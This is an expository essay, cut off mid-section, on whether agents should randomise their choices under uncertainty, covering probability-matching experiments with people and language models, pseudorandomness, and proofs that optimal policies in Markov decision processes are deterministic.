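# Does an unpredictable environment call for unpredictable behaviour? Randomised policies and goal-directed agents under uncertainty

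## The question and the terms it needs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, an animal, a firm, a machine) should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. One of its long-running disputes is about whether agents should choose at random. Most theorists of rational choice have held that a sensible agent works out which option is best and takes it, tossing a coin at most to break ties. Yet people toss coins over real decisions, and much animal behaviour looks random to those who study it. As Icard (2019) points out in *Why Be Random?*, the best-known arguments for randomising took their modern form within about a decade of one another: Émile Borel's on games in 1923, William Thompson's on learning in 1933 and Ronald Fisher's on the design of experiments in 1935.

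In the essay *Lawful Uncertainty*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) rejected the intuition that an agent should behave unpredictably when things like weather, prices, illness or the next card in a shuffled pack look random to it. He started from experiments in which people guessed the colours of cards and kept varying their guesses when they would have earned more by repeating one. He replied that "a random key does not open a random lock" (Read the Sequences edition). The lock has a definite shape, even if the person holding the keys does not know it, and picking keys at random does nothing to make them fit. Whatever the person does know about the lock favours some key over the others, so occasionally trying a different one for the sake of variety means acting against that information. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to irrational opponents, arguing that their disorder gives nobody a reason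 to stop thinking.

Readers of the original post objected that the best strategy in some games is random. Yudkowsky agreed for cases with a real opponent, where an agent wants to act in ways the other side cannot foresee. He attributed the gain to the harm this does to the opponent's planning, not to any cleverness in the randomness itself. Another commenter, Peter de Blanc, suspected that the objection confused an agent's ignorance of its own future actions with an opponent's ignorance of them. He had a point, and the confusion is broader still, because "unpredictable" can describe at least four different things.

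### Four things that can be unpredictable

The world can be unpredictable. A farmer cannot tell in March whether it will rain in June, and this uncertainty does not depend on how the farmer behaves.

An agent's actions can be unpredictable to others. A goalkeeper facing a penalty does not know which way the kicker will shoot, even if the kicker decided the night before.

An agent's actions can also be unpredictable to the agent itself. In *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, Zollman (2020) uses this to define a mixed strategy, the game theorists' name for a randomised choice. An agent prefers a mixed strategy if it prefers to be less certain of its own act than it could be. The uncertainty may come from a coin, a die, or a friend who chooses for the agent. Ordinary indecision does not count. Zollman's example is Julie, who has no idea what she will order for lunch tomorrow because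 she has not started to think about it. She would be adopting a mixed strategy only if she finished thinking and still left the order open.

Finally, an agent's goals can be unpredictable in two different ways. The agent may be unsure how to weigh the things it values. Zollman describes a traveller who can leave home early, which protects his career, or late, which gives him the morning with his family, and who cannot decide how much of one is worth giving up for the other. A stranger possibility is that the agent's goals themselves change by chance, as if a die decided each morning whether career or family counted that day. More thought might resolve the traveller's uncertainty, but it would not help the second agent, because the variation is built into what it wants. An agent can face random flight delays without being in either condition.

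An agent's uncertainty about its own action is separable from other people's uncertainty about it, although a coin toss usually produces both. Julie's oldest friend may know what she will order before she does, and a shopper with a written list that nobody else has seen is predictable only to herself. Zollman argues that in contests with a predictor, the agent benefits from the predictor's uncertainty, not its own. The agent would be just as content to settle on one act with certainty if the predictor still couldn't tell which. It accepts its own uncertainty because a coin toss can't hide the act from the predictor alone.

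### Policies, goals and utility

A driver comes to a stop sign at an empty crossing. Stopping takes time, uses fuel and wears the brakes, but driving through risks a fine, since a patrol officer may be watching from out of sight. Icard opens with this example, which comes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. It is simple enough to illustrate all the basic terms.

A *policy* is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation it can distinguish. "Stop if another car is in sight, otherwise drive through" is a policy. The driver could not follow the rule "Stop only if a patrol is hiding", because she cannot tell whether one is. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods by which programs learn to act from rewards, Murphy (2025) writes the policy as *a* = π(*z*), where *a* is the action and *z* is the agent's internal state, which it updates from its observations. The formula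 reflects the limit on what the agent can distinguish by leaving out the true state of the world, except in the simplified case where the agent can observe all of it.

A *deterministic policy* assigns one action to each situation, as in "always stop at a stop sign". A *randomised policy* assigns probabilities to the possible actions, and the agent chooses among them by chance, as in "roll a die at every stop sign and drive through on a six". The driver with the die is still following a fixed rule, although the resulting behaviour varies.

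The *goal system* is the part of an agent that ranks outcomes, separate from its beliefs and actions. This driver would rather get home early than late, and would prefer either to a fine. Her view that patrols are rare on this road is a belief and braking is an action, so neither is part of her goal system. In Murphy's diagram of an agent, the policy likewise picks the next action based on a goal that is stored elsewhere. An agent can therefore have random actions and perfectly stable goals, or the reverse.

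*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is by the lights of the goal system. Icard gives a ticket a utility of −20 and a single stop −1.1. *Expected utility* is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed. In symbols, if *s* runs over the possible states of the world,

EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *U*(*a*, *s*).

If the chance of a patrol is one in ten, driving through has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 0 = −2. Stopping has a utility of −1.1 whether or not anyone is watching, so with these numbers the driver should stop. The sum needs no separate term for dislike of risk because the standard theory already includes it in the utilities. A driver who dreads fines would have a figure below −20. For an agent that acts many times in a row, Murphy says the aim is to choose the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

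### Random to whom?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* notes that "random" in ordinary use is more or less interchangeable with "chancy". Chance in this sense is physical probability, a feature of the world itself. By this definition, a coin toss is a doubtful example of a random event, although it is the standard one. The statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers at Harvard build him a mechanical coin flipper, and Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) reported his finding that a coin launched in exactly the same way lands the same way. Everyday tosses vary because people don't launch the coin identically each time.

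Diaconis and two colleagues later predicted that a tossed coin should land on the side it started from about 51 per cent of the time, because people give it a slight wobble. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*, tested this with 48 people and 350,757 tosses. The coins landed on their starting side 50.8 per cent of the time, with clear differences between tossers, and heads came up in 50.0 per cent of all tosses. Two onlookers can therefore correctly give the same toss different odds. One who saw which side was up at the start should give that side a little over a half, while one who did not see should give it exactly a half.

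Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, bases a theory on this dependence on the observer. He imagines Alice tossing a fair coin while Bob guesses the result. If Bob has to guess before the toss, he is right half the time. If he guesses while the coin is in the air, its motion already determines the outcome, but he cannot measure that motion and is still right half the time. Instruments that record everything relevant don't help him if he has no time to solve the equations. If the instruments are connected to a computer fast enough to solve them before the coin lands, his guesses may improve a great deal. Only Bob's information and computing power change between these cases.

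On this view, a deterministic machine can produce randomness. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic procedure that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer sequence. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Goldreich counts the output as pseudorandom if no efficient procedure can tell it from a run of ideal coin tosses, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the input. Any efficient application designed for ideal coin tosses can use a pseudorandom sequence instead. Vadhan, in *Pseudorandomness*, speaks more loosely of objects that "look random" although their construction uses little or no randomness.

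A pseudorandom generator needs a seed from somewhere, and anyone who learns the seed can reproduce everything that follows. Goldreich explains that generators good enough for every efficient use exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Many uses require less. Icard observes that a device meant to fool an adversary has to be unpredictable to that adversary, whereas one that assigns patients to treatments without bias only has to be uncorrelated with the patients' traits, and that for some tasks it is enough to check whether the second hand of a clock shows an odd or an even number. Yudkowsky thought strong cryptographic generators were good enough in practice even against an opponent. For most purposes, then, an agent can follow a randomised policy even if its workings are deterministic.

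Much the same holds for randomness in the world. Another of Zollman's travellers has to choose between a short and a long connection, and puts the probability that her first flight will run late at 0.2. The delay might depend on weather that nobody could have forecast, or on a fault that a mechanic found an hour ago and has not yet reported. She uses 0.2 in her calculation either way, because the standard theory represents both chance in the world and ignorance of the world as probabilities. Goldreich even calls the question of whether the world is deterministic irrelevant, since what matters is how the world looks to an observer with limited powers. Some theorists think that ignorance can be too deep to express as a single number, which would change the calculation. Ignorance also differs from chance in that the traveller could remove it, in this case by phoning the mechanic.

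### When would an agent want the coin?

In Icard's version of the question, an agent has a set of actions *A*, the world is in one of a set of states *S*, and the action and the state together determine an outcome with a certain utility. The agent also has a coin with any bias it likes, and using the coin does not itself reduce utility. This enlarges its options from *A* to Δ(*A*), the set of all probability distributions over *A*. The driver can choose any probability of driving through, from 0 (always stop) to 1 (never stop). The question is when, if ever, it would be rational to choose a probability strictly between 0 and 1 and let the coin decide.

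The interesting cases are those in which the agent would *strictly* prefer to randomise. Nobody objects to the driver tossing a coin if stopping and driving through have exactly equal expected utility, but she could just as well pick the option that comes first in the alphabet. The economist Robert Aumann, whom Icard quotes, found it hard to accept that serious people would base important decisions on a coin toss. Zollman adds that indifference explains coin-tossing poorly. People go to some trouble to find a coin and often want a fair one, but an agent who was indifferent between the two options would not care whether the coin was biased.

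The coin in this set-up is assumed to be perfect, meaning that its results are unpredictable and independent of the state of the world. If it came up "short connection" on exactly the days when the first flight was punctual, it would forecast punctuality, and the traveller would want to use it. Icard grants the agent an ideal device because the case against randomising is supposed to hold even with such a device.

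Icard also assumes that the agent's choice does not causally affect the state of the world. Whether the driver stops, and how she decides, does not affect where the patrol is. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors against someone who learns your probabilities before choosing a move. If you are certain to play rock, your opponent plays paper, so you do best to play each move with probability one third. Icard sets such cases aside because the state then responds to the policy, and the benefit of randomising follows trivially. Zollman gives an everyday example. A judgmental acquaintance offers you a large cookie and a small one, and will think you greedy if you take the large one and unreasonably modest if you take the small one, but approves of people who toss a coin to decide.

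The assumption rules out cases in which tossing the coin itself makes the agent better or worse off, but it allows an opponent who is good at guessing the agent's choice without seeing it, perhaps from the same habits that led to the choice. The choice and the state are then correlated, although neither causes the other. Icard also does not assume at the outset that the agent has probabilities for the states.

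Choosing at random might still help an agent under several conditions. Someone may be trying to predict it. It may lack definite odds, or have to keep some average within a limit. It may forget what it has done, or be unable to tell one situation from another. It may still be learning which options give good results, or face a calculation too long to finish. Many relatives or copies of it may be exposed to the same risk, or it may be unsure what it ought to want.

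## How people bet on random sequences

In the card experiments behind Yudkowsky's essay, an experimenter turns over cards one at a time, 70 per cent of them blue and 30 per cent red, in an order with no pattern. Before each card, the subject predicts its colour, and in many versions earns a small sum for every correct prediction. Psychologists have run tasks of this kind since the early 1950s, often with coloured lights in place of cards. Subjects tended to predict blue about 70 per cent of the time and red about 30 per cent, although they had no way to tell which cards would be red. This is *probability matching*, which means predicting each outcome as often as it occurs. Researchers call the alternative, always predicting the most likely outcome, *maximising*.

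### What each way of guessing earns

A subject who always predicts blue is right whenever a blue card comes up, and so scores 0.70. A matcher predicts blue on 70 per cent of trials and is right on 70 per cent of those, then predicts red on the other 30 per cent and is right on 30 per cent of those:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

More generally, suppose the subject predicts blue with frequency *q* and the guesses are unrelated to the order of the cards. The score is 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), or 0.3 + 0.4*q*. Moving ten guesses in a hundred from red to blue therefore adds four points to the percentage score, right up to *q* = 1. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, whose account Yudkowsky quotes, reports that paid subjects predicted the more common colour 76 per cent of the time, which gives a score of about 0.60. Subjects usually seem to go slightly beyond matching like this when real money is at stake.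 The economist Nir Vulkan also discusses this "overmatching" in his review of the early experiments, *An Economist's Perspective on Probability Matching* (2000).

In *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, a review of later research, Koehler and James (2014) explain why the behaviour troubles theorists of rational choice. Anyone who bets on red accepts a 30 per cent chance of a prize when they could have had a 70 per cent chance of the same prize, so a taste for risk cannot justify the choice. *Explaining Human Choice Probabilities with Simple Vector Representations* (2025) considers the reverse task, where the aim is to avoid something such as a shock. The best policy in that task is to always choose the option least likely to deliver it, and spreading choices according to the odds ("antimatching") is again worse.

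The formula holds however the subject produces the mixture. Someone who always predicts the colour of the previous card follows a deterministic rule, yet will predict blue on 70 per cent of trials and score 0.58. Some people with low working-memory capacity seem to match in roughly this way. Predicting each colour about as often as it appears is therefore poor evidence that a subject is choosing at random.

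### A thousand trials at five cents

The notes in the Read the Sequences edition of Yudkowsky's essay trace the experiment to Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards's *Information versus Reward in Binary Choices* (1966). Its design differed from the ordinary card task. One of two lights came on in each of 1,000 trials, and the more common light came on 70 per cent of the time for some subjects and 60 per cent for others. On each trial, subjects could either watch which light came on or bet on one of the two. A correct bet won five cents and a wrong one lost five, but subjects who bet did not see the result, so they could learn about the lights only by giving up the chance to bet on that trial.

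Because wrong bets lose money here, the strategies differ proportionally more in profit than in the share of bets won. When one light comes on 70 per cent of the time, always betting on it earns an average of 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 cents a bet. A matcher earns 0.58 × 5 − 0.42 × 5 = 0.8 cents, or 60 per cent less. Betting on the more common light 76 per cent of the time earns just over one cent.

The best plan is to watch at the start until reasonably sure which light is more common, then bet on that light for the rest of the session. The subjects watched about ten times as often as this plan required and spread their watching over the whole session. They also divided their bets between the lights, many of them roughly in proportion to how often they had seen each one. Dawes wrote that subjects could not accept that they were unable to predict, "despite feedback through a thousand trials".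 His remark fits the ordinary card task better than this one, where subjects did not see how their bets turned out.

The extra watching may be more sensible than the divided bets, because watching when nothing has changed does less harm than missing a change. Navarro and Newell (2014), in *Information versus reward in a changing world*, programmed a model learner for the same kind of task, in which a correct bet earned one point and a wrong bet lost one. The model bet only when it reached 75 per cent confidence about which colour was more common. One version assumed that the odds never changed, and another allowed a 5 per cent chance of change on every trial. On a 50-trial sequence with fixed odds, the first version scored 29 and the second 21. When the odds changed partway through, the first fell to −11 and the second scored 15.

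Navarro and Newell also had 108 people play the game, and the players' behaviour best fitted a model in which the player expects more change than the game contained. In both versions of the model, though, the player never bets on the colour they rate less likely. The possibility of change is a reason to look again, but not to bet on red while blue still seems more common.

### Looking for patterns

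The experimenter knows that the order of the cards is random, but the subject may doubt it. If the order did follow a rule, someone who worked it out could predict every card, and would predict red 30 per cent of the time. On this view, matching is a by-product of the search for a rule.

Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008) tested this with a prediction task in which the order was random in the first half and contained a pattern in the second. They used the first half to classify people as matchers or maximisers. Koehler and James report that the matchers were more likely to find the pattern and benefit from it. In other experiments, when asked how they had decided, matchers described more complicated rules than maximisers did. *Cognitive limitation or sophistication?* (Schulze, Plonsky and Teodorescu, 2023) also reports an association between matching and pattern search.

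Wolford and colleagues (2004) made the colours alternate more often, which makes a sequence look more random to most people although it is less so, and their subjects maximised more. Subjects also matched less when they had to do a second task at the same time, as one would expect if matching came from an effortful search. Otto and colleagues (2011) found no such effect of a second task. Even if the effect is real, Koehler and James point out that matching could be easy to think of but take effort to carry out, since the matcher has to keep track of how many times they have guessed each colour.

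The association that Gaissmaier and Schooler found does not settle whether looking for patterns leads people to match or the other way round. People who have already decided to guess red three times in ten might look for patterns to work out when to do it. Koehler and James examined this in *Probability Matching in Choice under Uncertainty* (2009), using a bag of 30 green and 10 red marbles. Some participants saw 40 draws one after another, while others heard only the totals. For 20 further draws, at 50 cents for each correct prediction, some guessed draw by draw and others just stated how many times they would guess each colour. A person who only gives totals cannot exploit any pattern. All the groups matched to the same high degree, which lowered their expected earnings by $1.25 from the $7.50 expected from always guessing green. Searching for patterns may well sustain matching in long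 sequences, but people also match without it.

### Guesses without bets

Yudkowsky also objected to the pattern account because subjects who suspect a rule can test it without betting on it. They can privately predict red, bet on blue, and see which card comes up. This works in the ordinary card task because the experimenter turns the card over whatever the subject bets. Suppose a subject thinks she has worked out where the next five red cards will fall. If the order is random, all five guesses will come true only about once in 400 attempts (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024). If they do come true, she has lost five bets on blue and can start betting on her rule. Koehler and James make a similar argument and add that maximising takes so little effort that it leaves most of a person's attention free to look for patterns.

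People who settle on maximising do not always use that spare attention. In *Maximizing as satisficing*, Schulze, Gaissmaier and Newell compared groups with individuals on a task with a random part and a patterned part. The groups did as well as the best individuals in the random part but no better than the average individual in the patterned part. Recorded discussions linked failures in the patterned part to groups that had accepted maximising as "good enough" and stopped looking for a pattern. This is a weakness in how people follow Yudkowsky's advice, not in the advice itself.

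The advice does fail when a person can learn only by betting. A diner who always eats at one restaurant learns nothing about the other by privately guessing that it is better. Trying the option that currently looks worse can then be worth the expected loss, though whether to choose the moment at random is a separate question about exploration. In Tversky and Edwards's task, by contrast, a bet on the rarer light taught the subject nothing, so a subject who wanted to test a theory had to give up a bet and watch.

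### A strategy that does not come to mind

Yudkowsky suspected a simpler explanation, that the subjects never thought of betting on blue every time. Koehler and James found good evidence for this in 2010. They set out ten pairs of upturned cups, one green and one red in each pair, and hid a dollar coin under one cup in each pair. They chose that cup using a ten-sided die with seven green faces and three red ones. Participants marked one cup in each pair and kept the coins they found. The two most common responses were to mark all ten green cups and to mark seven green and three red.

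Before revealing the coins, the experimenters described two imaginary players. Mike had chosen green ten times, and John had chosen green seven times and red three. Over 40 per cent of the participants who had matched now picked Mike's strategy as the better one. In a second study, participants who compared the two strategies before playing were more likely to maximise. Many matchers, then, had chosen without considering maximising.

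Koehler and James think that matching comes to mind first because people automatically translate odds into an expected total. Someone who hears about the die expects seven greens and three reds, which is the correct expected total but the wrong guide to betting on any particular roll. Their next paper, *Banking on a Bad Bet* (2011), tested this by making it harder to think of the bets as a series. One group bet on the same 70/30 game ten times. The other bet once on each of ten different games, such as a wheel of fortune and a draw of ping-pong balls, all with 70/30 odds. In the first group, 38 per cent matched exactly and 44 per cent maximised. In the second, 3 per cent matched and 70 per cent maximised. Both groups faced the same odds, so the difference cannot be due to ignorance of the odds or confusion about how to use them in a single bet.

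Rubinstein (2002) found similar behaviour in students who knew the odds and saw no sequence. They guessed the colours of five cards in sealed envelopes, drawn from a deck of 100 in which 36 were green, 25 blue, 22 yellow and 17 brown. Guessing green for all five gives 1.8 correct guesses on average. In classes of 50 and 74 students, only 42 and 38 per cent did so. About 30 per cent of the students guessed colours in rough proportion to the deck, typically two greens and one of each other colour, which gives 1.36 correct guesses on average.

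### Practice, schooling and other animals

Perhaps people would maximise with enough practice. Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002), in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, paid people for correct predictions and told them after every 50 trials how well they had done and how well an optimal strategy would have done. They counted someone as a maximiser after 50 consecutive predictions of the likelier outcome. Six of 16 people reached this standard in an experiment of 300 trials, and eight of 12 in one of 1,800 trials. The samples are small, but the results show that matching is not a fixed habit. Koehler and James were more struck by how long people took, given the repeated hints that a better strategy existed.

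Feedback helps people maximise even when it adds no information. Newell and Rakow (2007) told people the exact odds beforehand, and those who saw the results of their predictions still moved further towards maximising than those who did not. Koehler and James suggest that the cause is ordinary reward learning. Guesses of the more likely colour are rewarded more often, so people gradually make more of them, whatever strategy they consciously favour.

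This would also explain why several non-human species maximise in such tasks, as do very young children, some of whom cannot say which outcome is more common. Animals do show a different kind of matching. Herrnstein, in *Rational Choice Theory*, describes a "matching law" by which animals and people divide their behaviour until every option they still use gives the same average reward. When food builds up at a spot while the animal is away, this can mean visiting two spots regularly. In the card task, a guess of red is rewarded 30 per cent of the time and a guess of blue 70 per cent, however often each is made, so the averages can never be equal. The law can therefore hold in this task only if the animal drops one option, and an animal that drops red is maximising.

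Formal training appears to matter less than willingness to reconsider. In *Is probability matching smart?* (2003), West and Stanovich gave two such problems to 1,557 university students, and maximising was not the majority response. Maximisers had higher scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, but had not taken more courses in mathematics or statistics. Kogler and Kühberger (2007) described Rubinstein's envelope task to one group as a lottery and to another as a test of statistical competence, advising the second group to reconsider their answers. In the first group 15 per cent maximised, compared with 43 per cent in the second. People still match in more recent research. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia, Gui and colleagues included a matching problem in a survey of 2,058 Americans and reproduced the earlier findings.

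Blue is the better bet because of the odds and the independence of the cards, and it would still be better if every subject matched. The head counts can't establish this, but the experiments can show which conditions lead people to the better policy and whether they doubt the assumptions that make it better. Some biologists have proposed that evolution favoured matching in populations whose members all face the same risk, but matching would then benefit the lineage, not a laboratory subject who is paid by the card.

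### Language models

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, a 2025 paper, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o was not a matcher, even though language models generate text by sampling from a probability distribution over possible next words.

That paper used the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which a player sees boxes of two colours, guesses which colour hides a token and decides how much to stake. GPT-4o consistently chose the majority colour under nearly all wordings of the prompt. It also staked much the same amount at odds of 9 to 1 as at 6 to 4, so it made little use of the odds beyond picking the likelier colour.

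People and language models can make similar choices on average through different processes. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) gave both groups repeated choices with feedback. Both gave too little weight to rare events overall, but the models reacted far more strongly to the most recent outcomes than people did.

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked six models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter the rest of the time. There was no prize and nothing to predict, so a model that followed the instruction would have produced matching frequencies. When the models reasoned before answering at unequal odds, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the likelier letter every time. GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies, while the stated odds implied about 166 exceptions. Foster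 calls the same tendency in another model, Gemma 4, the opposite of human matching. This tendency is a failure to randomise on request and does not show that the models had worked out the better bet.

When Foster showed the models their own earlier choices, two of them began choosing so that their totals matched the stated probabilities. Asked to pick a letter with probability one third in each of ten decisions, Gemma 4 picked it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. Independent draws would have produced that count in about 12 of the 48. All six models came close to the stated probabilities when they had access to a random-number generator.

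## Why a coin adds nothing when the odds are known

In the card task, a subject's score rises linearly with the share of guesses that go to blue, so the subject does best by always guessing blue. The same linear relationship holds for any decision where an agent knows the odds and wants the highest expected utility, which explains why so many decision theorists have seen little use for randomising.

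### The averaging argument

Take the driver at the stop sign again, with a one in ten chance of a patrol. Driving through has an expected utility of −2 and stopping has −1.1. If she drives through with probability *q*, her expected utility is

*q* × (−2) + (1 − *q*) × (−1.1) = −1.1 − 0.9*q*.

A fair coin gives her −1.55, halfway between the two. She does best at *q* = 0, which means not using the coin.

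The general proof has three steps. Let δ(*a*) be the probability that the agent's chance device picks action *a*, and *p*(*s*) the probability that the world is in state *s*. The device is independent of the state, so the chance of both together is δ(*a*) × *p*(*s*), and the randomised policy has the expected utility

EU(δ) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) Σₐ δ(*a*) *U*(*a*, *s*).

Next, swap the order of the two sums, which leaves the total unchanged:

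EU(δ) = Σₐ δ(*a*) [Σₛ *p*(*s*) *U*(*a*, *s*)] = Σₐ δ(*a*) EU(*a*).

The expected utility of the mixture is therefore a weighted average of the expected utilities of the actions in it. Finally, let *M* be the expected utility of the best action. The mixture falls short of *M* by

*M* − EU(δ) = Σₐ δ(*a*) [*M* − EU(*a*)],

and no term in this sum is negative. The shortfall is zero only if every action that the device might pick has an expected utility of exactly *M*.

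A mixture can thus tie with the best action, but only when all the actions in the mixture are equally good. For the driver this happens when the chance of a patrol is 5.5 per cent. Both options are then worth −1.1, so the coin's bias makes no difference. She should drive through at 5 per cent and stop at 6 per cent. Zollman makes the point informally by asking why anyone would mix a worse option with a better one.

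Sometimes several actions tie for best while others are worse. Icard imagines an experiment with four participants, two of whom get a treatment. The experimenter is certain that only one trait could affect the outcome, and that exactly two of the four have it. She learns most if each group contains one person with the trait and one without. Four of the six possible divisions do this, and she can choose among those four at random. If she draws from all six, she has a one in three chance of putting both people with the trait in the same group, and then she cannot separate the trait's effect from the treatment's.

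### What an exception has to break

Icard states the argument more generally in terms of a value function *V*, which assigns a number to every policy, randomised or not. The function is *convex* if, for any two policies δ₁ and δ₂ and any *r* between 0 and 1,

*V*(*r*δ₁ + (1 − *r*)δ₂) ≤ *r* *V*(δ₁) + (1 − *r*) *V*(δ₂).

If *V* is convex, a mixture is never worth more than the average of its parts. Expected utility meets this condition because it values a mixture at exactly that average. Every randomised policy in Icard's set-up is a mixture of deterministic ones, so if *V* is convex, some deterministic policy is at least as good as any randomised one. Icard adds that a similar proof works for infinitely many actions and states. A coin can therefore help only if the value function is not convex, or if the coin lets the agent do something that no mixture of its deterministic policies could.

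Convexity can fail in rock-paper-scissors against someone who learns your probabilities. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, playing any one move with certainty is worth −1, but playing each a third of the time is worth 0. The mixture is worth more than the average of the three moves because the opponent's move depends on δ, whereas the proof used the same *p*(*s*) for every δ.

Other reasons for randomising apply only where another of the proof's assumptions fails. An agent that lacks definite odds has no *p*(*s*) to put into the sum, and a limit on some average may rule out the action with the highest expected utility. Poor memory can prevent an agent from carrying out the deterministic plans that would do as well as its coin. The proof also assumes that finding the best action takes no effort, which is false when it requires a long calculation, as it often does for an agent still learning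 its options. When relatives share a risk, the long-run growth of the family line may differ from the average of what its members can expect. An agent unsure of its goals may have no single utility function *U*.

### Choices in sequence

A coin also adds nothing over a long series of decisions. Suppose an agent's policy calls for coin tosses at various points over the next month. The agent could make all the tosses on the first morning, write down the results and consult the list as needed, without changing any of the odds. Once it has the list, it is following a deterministic plan, so the original policy was in effect a lottery over deterministic plans. By the averaging argument, at least one of those plans is as good as the lottery itself.

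Game theorists call this equivalence Kuhn's theorem, and it holds only if the agent remembers what it has seen and done. Icard notes that it also covers computer programs that use random numbers, if the range of possible inputs is finite and the resources used in computation are ignored. The best plan may still be complicated, because it might prescribe a different action for every possible history, and the number of histories grows very quickly.

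The answer is much simpler for a *Markov decision process* (MDP). *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes on the theory of reinforcement learning, defines an MDP by five components: a set of states; a set of actions; the probability *P*ₐ(*s*, *s*′) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′; the reward *r*ₐ(*s*) for taking action *a* in state *s*; and a discount factor 0 ≤ γ < 1. The odds of the next state depend only on the current state and action, however the agent reached the current state. In a finite MDP, the sets of states and actions are both finite.

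The discount factor γ multiplies the value of a reward *t* periods away by γ^*t*. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, also interpret discounting as counting rewards in full, but with a chance of 1 − γ in each period that everything stops. When γ = 0.9, that chance is one in ten.

Let *v*\*(*s*) be the most that any policy can expect to earn from state *s* onwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

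*v*\*(*s*) = maxₐ { *r*ₐ(*s*) + γ Σ *P*ₐ(*s*, *s*′) *v*\*(*s*′) },

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. The best an agent can do from here is to take the action with the highest total of reward now and discounted value later, assuming that it also acts well later.

### A machine that may break down

A workshop owner has a machine that is either working or broken. In each period, she can run a working machine hard or service it while running it more gently. Running it hard earns 10 but breaks it with probability 0.2. Servicing it earns 8 and never breaks it. A broken machine earns nothing, and repairing it takes one period and costs 20. The discount factor is 0.9.

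Write *W* for the value of having a working machine and *B* for that of having a broken one. Under any of the policies below, *B* = −20 + 0.9*W*. If she always services the machine, then

*W* = 8 + 0.9*W*, so *W* = 80.

If she always runs it, then

*W* = 10 + 0.9 (0.8*W* + 0.2*B*), which simplifies to 0.118*W* = 6.4, so *W* ≈ 54.2.

If she tosses a fair coin each period, her average reward from a working machine is 9 and the chance of a breakdown is 0.1. Then

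*W* = 9 + 0.9 (0.9*W* + 0.1*B*), which simplifies to 0.109*W* = 7.2, so *W* ≈ 66.1.

Changing the coin's bias does not help. If she runs the machine with probability *q*, its value is (8 − 1.6*q*) / (0.1 + 0.018*q*), which falls as *q* rises, from 80 at *q* = 0 to 54.2 at *q* = 1. Tossing a fair coin once at the start and sticking to the result would give her 67.1, the midpoint of 80 and 54.2. Tossing it afresh each period gives slightly less, 66.1. This is a different lottery because it also includes plans that switch back and forth, but no plan in it is worth more than 80.

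The Bellman equation confirms that constant servicing is best. With *W* = 80, a broken machine is worth −20 + 72 = 52. Running the machine once and servicing it ever after is worth 10 + 0.9 (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 52) = 76.96, whereas servicing it from the start is worth 80. Skipping one service therefore costs the owner 3.04, and tossing a fair coin once to decide whether to skip it costs half that on average. The randomness of the breakdowns affects the decision only through the weights 0.8 and 0.2. If repairs cost about 3.11 instead of 20, the two options would tie, and the owner could choose between them by coin toss every time without loss.

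### Why the best policy is always deterministic

The same result holds for any finite MDP with a discount factor γ below 1. The proof in *The Fundamental Theorem* treats the right-hand side of the Bellman equation as a procedure that takes a guess at the value of every state and returns a revised guess. Applying the procedure to two different guesses shrinks the largest gap between them at any state to at most γ times its former size. With repetition, all starting guesses therefore converge to the same values, which are the only solution of the equation.

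Given those values, each action in a state has a single total, its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of what follows, even if the action could lead to a thousand different states. An agent that randomises in that state gets a weighted average of these totals, which cannot exceed the largest one. This is the earlier averaging argument, applied one state at a time. A policy that always takes an action with the largest total, called a *greedy* policy, earns exactly *v*\*. If two actions tie for the largest total, the agent can pick either one and always take it.

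Using the past, for instance by running the machine only after three quiet periods, can't increase the expected reward a policy can achieve. The proof shows that for any starting state and any policy, however much history and chance it uses, there is a policy that takes only the current state as input and produces the same discounted expected number of visits to every pair of state and action. The expected reward depends only on those numbers, so it is the same for both policies.

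The lecture notes *Infinite horizon MDPs* state that for any policy that varies over time, uses history and randomises, there is a deterministic policy based only on the current state that performs as well. Often it performs better. According to *Bellman Equations and Optimal Policies*, if a policy sometimes takes an action that has a lower value under that policy than another action available in the same state, switching to the greedy action strictly improves performance from at least one state.

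Kaelbling and colleagues credit Ronald Howard with showing that one fixed rule can be optimal from every starting state. The mathematics is now in little doubt, because Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2026) give a computer-checked proof in *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards*.

The theorem's conditions matter, but relaxing them seldom makes randomising useful. With a fixed end date, the best rule can change as the end approaches, but it is still deterministic. If the workshop closes for good tonight, for example, the owner should run the machine today, because a breakdown will cost her nothing. If there are infinitely many actions, there may be no best one. Someone who receives any number she names below 1 can always name a higher one, and randomising doesn't help, because the expected payoff of any lottery over such numbers is also below 1. When the states form a continuum, as with temperatures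 or positions, the proof needs further technical conditions, which *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (2023) sets out. A second player with opposed interests makes more difference, and the textbook chapter *Markov decision problems* warns that some conclusions about a single decision-maker do not carry over to such games.

### When the agent cannot see the state

The workshop owner can see whether her machine works, but under *partial observability* an agent's observations do not reveal the full state of the world. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building where one corridor looks much like another. One possible argument for varying such an agent's behaviour is that it could otherwise make the same mistake over and over.

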